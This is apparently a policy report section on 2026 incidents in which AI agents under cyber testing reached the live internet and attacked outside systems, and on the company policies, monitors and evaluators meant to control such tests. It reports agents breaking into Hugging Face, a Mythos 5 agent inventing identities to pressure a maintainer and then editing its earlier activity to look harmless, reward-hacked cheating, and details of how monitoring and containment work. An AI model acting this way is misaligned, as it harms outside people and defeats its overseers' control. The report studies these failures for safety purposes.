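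ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer, but this does not show that a Google model was involved. The article goes too far in tracing all the incidents known by then to Irregular, because the attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own environment. But eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) rightly points to the shared supplier, because when three competing developers use the same outside evaluator, one faulty set-up can expose third parties to all their models.

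### Internet access allowed on purpose: the AISI test

AISI's own incident occurred in late July, while it was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. But AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

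In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

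On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself in real time. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI about the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. It misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages and accounts for others to use, and later agents found them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's model had left behind.

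Each of these failures calls for a different precaution. A simple network check before the first run could have revealed Irregular's open connection. AISI needed to decide more strictly when to allow internet access, and for what. OpenAI's problem is harder, because the company had tested its sandbox and the agents still found flaws nobody knew about. A developer in that position needs another barrier behind the sandbox and someone watching who can stop the test.

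### How often it happens

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved a break-in, which is about one in 23,500, or 0.004 per cent. The risk in any single run is therefore low, but developers do many runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in at this rate is about 35 per cent after 10,000 runs and passes 50 per cent after about 16,300.

One bad run can also harm many people, which an authority would miss if it looked only at the share of runs that went wrong. Mythos 5, for example, published a package that ran on 15 systems, none of which the model had chosen as a target.

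The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from one challenge with an unlucky name, so the average of one in 23,500 mixes tests that posed little danger with a few that were very likely to go wrong. In AISI's test, where every agent had open internet access, about one run in 12 involved an unsanctioned action. That is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, although AISI counted lesser misconduct as well as break-ins. At OpenAI the agents recruited one another, so once there was a way into Hugging Face, hundreds used it within hours. A very large accident can therefore happen even when the average rate is low, and an authority would learn more from the rate in the most exposed environment.

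California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint against OpenAI gives a larger count. It states that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". That figure may include incidents that harmed nobody outside the company, such as an agent using a forbidden internal message board. The complaint also alleges further attacks on outside systems, including foreign government databases with health information, but it accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 80 were serious.

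### Alignment failure or security lapse

A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. People disagree about whether the accidents of 2026 were failures of alignment or ordinary security lapses, and the answer affects what a rule on testing should require. Better isolation may be enough if the set-up is at fault, but if the problem is the model, even a well-built test environment may eventually fail to contain it.

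Anthropic considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had instructed Claude to attack and wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Cyber ranges often contain realistic details, so Claude could not tell that a target was real just because it looked real. The internal research model, the newest of the three models, stopped when it concluded that it had broken into a real system.

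This defence works better for how the models reached the internet than for what they did there. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually identified the company as real but continued each time. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Anthropic concedes that the model did not behave well in going as far as it did, and cautions that three isolated incidents cannot show that newer models behave better.

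OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned. It found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. This is strong evidence that part of the problem existed before the test began. The set-up also mattered. In an evaluation OpenAI designed after the attack, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

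Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That is evidence against malice, but the agents could do harm without it. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

California's attorney general rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack entirely foreseeable, arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. This argument concerns OpenAI's responsibility and doesn't rule out misalignment, since a developer that knows its models cheat can foresee that they may cheat during a test.

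The AISI case is the hardest to classify. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* highlights the signs of deception, while the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI listed five possible contributing factors, several of which were AISI's own choices. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behavior. AISI does not know when or to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

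Hugging Face detected the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it to its own models. This makes it unlikely that the events were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' models, as Pinsent Masons reports some commentators suspected.

Isolation and good behaviour can each limit the harm when the other fails. A sealed network would have prevented the break-ins at Irregular even with a badly behaved model, and a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done less damage despite the open connection. Both failed at once at OpenAI, which now requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning during such tests. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits.

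## What AI companies' own safety policies require of testing

OpenAI imposed its new monitoring requirement on itself. Frontier developers publish such rules in safety policies. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind has a similar Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI partly drew on when it chose which dangers to track.

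Typically, the developer names a danger, such as large-scale hacking, defines a capability threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, and someone in the company decides whether they are good enough for the model to move to the next stage. If the safeguards are required only at release, the policy does little to make the tests themselves safe.

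### OpenAI's two hacking thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far below that level. The framework has two thresholds for hacking.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
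| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Apply security controls during development; add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level; keep sufficient safeguards in place during development, whatever the plans for release |

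OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for a deeper study, such as one by outside evaluators. The group considers all the evidence, so a score alone does not determine whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

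The framework also calls for eliciting the model's full capabilities, using the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. But its chapter on measuring capabilities has no rule on isolating the test.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which it calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the rewrite introduced roadmaps with detailed safety goals and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. Later changes to thresholds, through version 3.3 in May 2026, concern automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, and none adds a hacking threshold like OpenAI's "Critical" level.

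The reports cover more than deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some unreleased models and has sections on review before internal deployment and on sandboxing and monitoring during training and evaluations. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) notes that one of these models is more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic's staff use it heavily. Because of the accidents in its cyber tests, Anthropic raised its risk rating for smaller hazards, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low".

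A risk report of this kind shows outsiders how worried the company is, but it mostly describes precautions the company has chosen. When a company sets a threshold, it commits in advance to act on a test result.

### Whether the policies covered the July tests

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, as High. Its policy required safeguards against misuse only for outside release, so they did not apply to an internal test. The policy required safeguards against misbehaviour for "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, which is large-scale, but it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment. Only a few staff used the other model, the research model that did most of the damage.

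OpenAI could have applied stricter rules anyway. Its framework allows it to cover a model during development if it foresees a severe risk, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI also warned in the framework that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. It had foreseen the general danger more than a year earlier but had not set a clear duty for cyber tests in response.

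In July, OpenAI ran the cyber tests without its production safeguards or its reasoning monitors. According to OpenAI's technical report, the monitors were missing because the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of models for programming rather than on research. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had said it focused on internal deployments and major training runs because it considered them the riskiest. By either account, OpenAI had underestimated the risk of its cyber tests.

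Anthropic had also switched off its public filters and monitoring for the tests at Irregular, although the models kept their safety training. It now accepts that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and concedes that its instructions to Claude did not limit where it could look for the flag.

### Astra, from first warning to release

The Critical level, unlike High, clearly applies before release. OpenAI first had to use it for Astra. When OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. It extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

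This was less than the full halt the framework requires for a Critical model, but OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. For a model forecast to reach that level, the framework requires only additional safeguards. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

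On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. Because Astra might have learned the published flaws in ExploitBench during training, OpenAI had built a second test from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Despite the doubt about what counts as a "hardened" target, OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

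In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. In a test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra does not refuse every such attempt, OpenAI also relies on its filters and on monitoring users.

To check for a repeat of the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and left other systems within reach as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence that OpenAI had reduced the behaviour behind the attack, but weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already seen.

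OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations would get access first, and paying ChatGPT customers within days. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits on the strongest hacking functions would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

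Reaching the highest danger level in OpenAI's policy therefore delayed parts of the work by weeks but did not prevent the model's public release. That is consistent with the framework, which allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are sufficient. But the 2025 version did not specify what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. For Astra, the company worked out the requirements while developing the model and then judged for itself that it had met them.

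Anthropic also limits hacking functions according to who the user is. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access that the company introduced in October. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 without special access and under two of these levels, making five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attacks. Without special access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The model succeeded in 4 of the 50 with the access meant for defenders, and in 34 with the access meant for authorised attack testers. Releasing such a model therefore involves several decisions about who may use which version. For the level with the fewest restrictions, Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together.

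### What OpenAI changed in its tests

After July, OpenAI began to treat the test environment as something a model might break. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer, behind two independent layers of network isolation, so a model that gets through one barrier should still meet another. OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to the outside evaluators that run its riskier tests. This matters because OpenAI's own isolation would not have prevented the accident at Irregular.

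OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are on call around the clock for alerts suggesting that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

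A model could therefore keep acting for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That delay would have been short enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's production systems. It would have been too long for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, which ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. When OpenAI published the rule, pausing a test still depended on people, but the company was working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responded.

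In September, with the new monitoring system in place, a model in training reached the live internet because of a mistake in the network settings. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This real incident is better evidence of how the system performs than OpenAI's replay of the July records, in which the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. But the September incident also shows that the stricter isolation still had a flaw.

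OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. This gives a developer under commercial pressure a reason to monitor less, and a voluntary policy does not prevent it from doing so.

### Safety cases and later revisions

In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. It requires a developer to explain why its precautions will work, while a capability threshold only sets the point at which the developer should be more careful. For the July tests, OpenAI would have had to explain why agents could not misuse the internet-connected package service. OpenAI had seen agents take control of that service days before the attack.

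By November, OpenAI's own procedures included safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Tests in the research stage rely mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because OpenAI cannot yet be confident that the model will behave. The company also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research system.

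This closes much of the gap in the 2025 framework, because research is now a stage with its own protections. But the process remains internal. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, and a company that both writes and judges a safety case can overlook the same risks at both steps.

### Anthropic's halt and restart

On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Tests of Opus 5.5 published in October show that Anthropic had resumed cyber testing by then. In July, it had promised to monitor test records continuously and check its outside evaluators more rigorously, both sensible responses to the mistake at Irregular.

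*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for misuse by business customers without Anthropic keeping their data. The system may catch a customer who uses Claude for an attack, but it does nothing to contain a test.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, ahead of schedule, the company completed a goal to improve its internal search for ways around its filters. The goal concerned chemical and biological weapons rather than cyber tests.

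### Who can change or waive the rules

AI companies can rewrite their own safety policies. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was revising its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even without a revision, OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They may also lower the required safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. In that case, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

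*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, welcomes the framework's attention to misbehaviour during internal deployment. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Astra supports this criticism, because OpenAI found the safeguards sufficient but outsiders had no fixed standard for checking that judgement.

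Anthropic published four versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between 24 February and 26 May 2026. The first, version 3.0, made the most important change. Under the 2025 policy, a model that had passed a threshold needed specified safeguards, and if they were not ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk in the meantime. The company had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It paused some of its work after the July accidents, but because pausing is optional, outsiders cannot hold the company to it.

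In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The disclosure was honest and the argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could not have doubled the interval itself if someone else had set it.

Companies' safety policies are now subject to some outside checks. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Parts of a company's policy can also become legally binding, so OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice.

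Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a further promise on 29 September 2026, when their heads and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check, for example, whether OpenAI's monitors were running during a test. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored the auditor would risk its reputation and its relations with the government rather than a fine.

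### The case for flexible rules

The companies have a serious argument for setting their own rules, because they see new abilities first and can change a test environment in days. OpenAI required monitoring for many tests within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and in September it paused training and testing of its most powerful models. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic argues that rules in a fast-moving field should be proportionate and open to revision, and it concluded after its first year under the original policy that it needed more flexibility.

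But flexibility also contributed to the July accident. OpenAI could decide which work was risky enough to monitor, and it left out the cyber tests. Its staff were also free to let a test continue on 27 June after agents had misused the network. A fixed rule could have required them to stop the test, though it might have been clumsy in other cases.

Competition is a further difficulty. OpenAI has called on leading developers to adopt common standards and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that cautious companies do not suffer commercially. One company's policy cannot protect them, because it does not bind the others.

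## Government institutes and outside firms that run the tests

Public institutes in Britain and the United States also test frontier models, as do private evaluators that developers bring in. These outside testers can check some of what developers claim, but they need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI is part of the technology secretary's department (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). It has no regulatory power and tests models under voluntary agreements with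 OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

AISI usually gets a model before its public release, often with many of the public version's restrictions removed. It can read at least some models' written reasoning, which it used in its work on Astra. But developers do not tell it how they trained their models.

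The institute also tests the models' safeguards. In spring 2026 its staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI tells the developer about such weaknesses, and the developer tries to fix them and reports back. AISI publishes some of its results, including its findings on Mythos Preview, which came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. It shares much of its other research only with certain companies and government agencies, and its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements.

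### The US centre

The American institute was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and officials linked the removal of "safety" to a new focus on innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, within the Commerce Department.

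CAISI, the US centre, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A government loan raises its funds for 2026 to about $15 million. AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Like AISI, the centre tests models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. But in July AISI published an assessment, done jointly with the centre, of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking ability.

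The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor resigned within months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others expect the connection to bring the centre more attention and money.

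When Transformer described the centre in July, its duties had no basis in statute. A House committee had approved a bill to write the centre into law, with $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre, but the power to stop a release would require a further law.

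### Neither institute can block a release

AISI does not approve or ban models (Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). Britain's October plans for protection against AI threats did not change this. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans created no new regulatory powers and placed no obligations on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In the United States, developers and other federal agencies do not have to follow the centre's advice.

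The US government can still restrict a model by other means. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model concerned only days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A government that has a capable testing body and the power to restrict models may therefore still not base its decisions on the tests.

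### What a government test can add

AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows the value of letting testers choose what they test. AISI tested the model before release, in a simulation with the cyber filters off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on) against a target outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

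OpenAI's own test with bait systems had found the opposite of AISI's result, with Astra behaving better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be correct, because the two tests offered the models different opportunities to misbehave. But a reader who had only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was the safer model when running without filters, which AISI's result makes doubtful.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state the scope more clearly, complete attacks occurred only occasionally.

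The result is limited because Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently. AISI also drew on earlier incidents to design the test, and it acknowledges that finding entirely new kinds of failure remains an open problem. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks, so the figure is a better guide to the danger of testing Astra without filters than to that of the public product.

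AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so customers and legislators could not consider it at the launch. Any effect the result had on the release would have depended on what AISI told OpenAI privately and how OpenAI responded.

### Private evaluators: who pays, who grants access, who publishes

Commercial firms such as Irregular sell testing to developers. They build the tests and often host them on their own systems. Research organisations such as the non-profit METR and Apollo Research more often study how a model behaves, including whether it cheats or deceives.

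Irregular's published assessment of Astra used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra did much better than the model Irregular compared it with, but neither solved a challenge in the hardest category. Irregular also thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. The thanks do not discredit the results, but firms in this business need developers to keep hiring them.

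In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation, one developer said it had sometimes paid private consultants, but that the payment did not depend on what they found. That removes the most direct incentive to please the client. Evaluators may still worry about losing the next contract or their access to the developer's models, and losing access matters even to those that take no fee.

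The developer decides which version of a model an evaluator sees. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without the usual guardrails, along with access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

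METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's systems much more closely in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI's premises, where they were accompanied, used OpenAI's devices, and had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI later said it had fixed in its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

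### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside a developer and can examine training and internal use as well as a nearly finished model. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessments under the White House Accord.

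| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; scope of a second study, on monitoring, not yet settled |
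| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The evaluators can see material that outsiders rarely get, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). It may also ask for confidential material to be removed from Apollo's two public reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for this simply because a finding is unfavourable.

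Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot. But outsiders may be unable to check a conclusion if OpenAI has withheld the evidence for it, and they cannot easily tell whether a security reason for withholding it is real or merely convenient.

In interviews, Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

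In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews with employees because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

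The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise. He objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, who recalls outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access. Balesni may bear a grudge, but the published limits support the criticism even without his account.

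The pilot might still have helped in July. OpenAI traced the first message between its agents to a training run in May, so a study like METR's could have found an early sign of the problem. But none of the four tasks, as OpenAI describes them, includes checking that a cyber test is isolated. In June, on-call staff advised that a test could continue. An evaluator who could read internal messages might have questioned that advice, but one limited to training records would probably not have known about it.

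### Dependence on consent

When a developer controls access to a model, outside testers may be unable to finish their work. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own tests confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

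An institute can also lose access entirely. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although it had given American bodies access. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

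Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). In October, Britain announced that it had regained access to models before release (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). By then, AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that access would continue but warned that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

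Defenders of voluntary access can point to its results. OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that AISI found. Developers also legitimately worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor, and they may show more to a tester they trust than to an inspector they must admit.

However, a developer is most tempted to refuse access when it expects a bad result, and a voluntary agreement does not prevent that. A legal right of access would, but it would only partly solve Britain's problem, because the obstacle in late September was a request from Washington. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in the country, though an American company might then face conflicting demands from the two governments.

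### Several developers, one supplier

The accidents at Irregular showed that a shared supplier can spread one mistake across competing companies. Each company may also assume that the supplier or another customer has checked the set-up.

A specialist firm can give several companies' models the same test, which makes the results easier to compare, and when it corrects a fault, all its customers benefit. Dividing the work among more firms would limit the reach of any single mistake, but more organisations would hold powerful models with their safeguards off, and each would need to isolate them well and protect them from theft.

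Moving the tests to a government institute would not remove the danger, since AISI had its own accident in July. On 1 October AISI described security changes to its test environment and acknowledged that work remained. The developer could have someone else check the network before the first run, whoever hosts the test.

### Scarce staff

Few people can design a hard hacking test, contain it and interpret the result, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions to work there. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress in July that the US centre has the same difficulty recruiting testers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write the centre into law, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million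 a year, ten times its present budget.

The need for security clearance makes it even harder to find staff. If a test uses secret vulnerabilities or intelligence about real attackers, the government needs technically skilled people whom it trusts with classified material. AISI recruits partly from Britain's intelligence agencies, which helps, but a clearance requirement would rule out some foreign researchers, and one of AISI's team leaders is American.

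Both governments hope to attract experts for a few years of public service, which Kratsios calls "tours of duty". These recruits bring current knowledge of how AI companies work, but also ties to them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Burns's removal from the US centre, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, may discourage others from leaving a company for government.

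Institutes can also use outside experts. AISI built its Zero Energy range with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, according to Help Net Security. A draft American bill would go further by having the US centre license private organisations to audit models. The centre would then need fewer testers of its own, but it would still need staff who could recognise a bad audit, and the auditors would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

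## Government review before release: the voluntary US framework and the mandatory alternative

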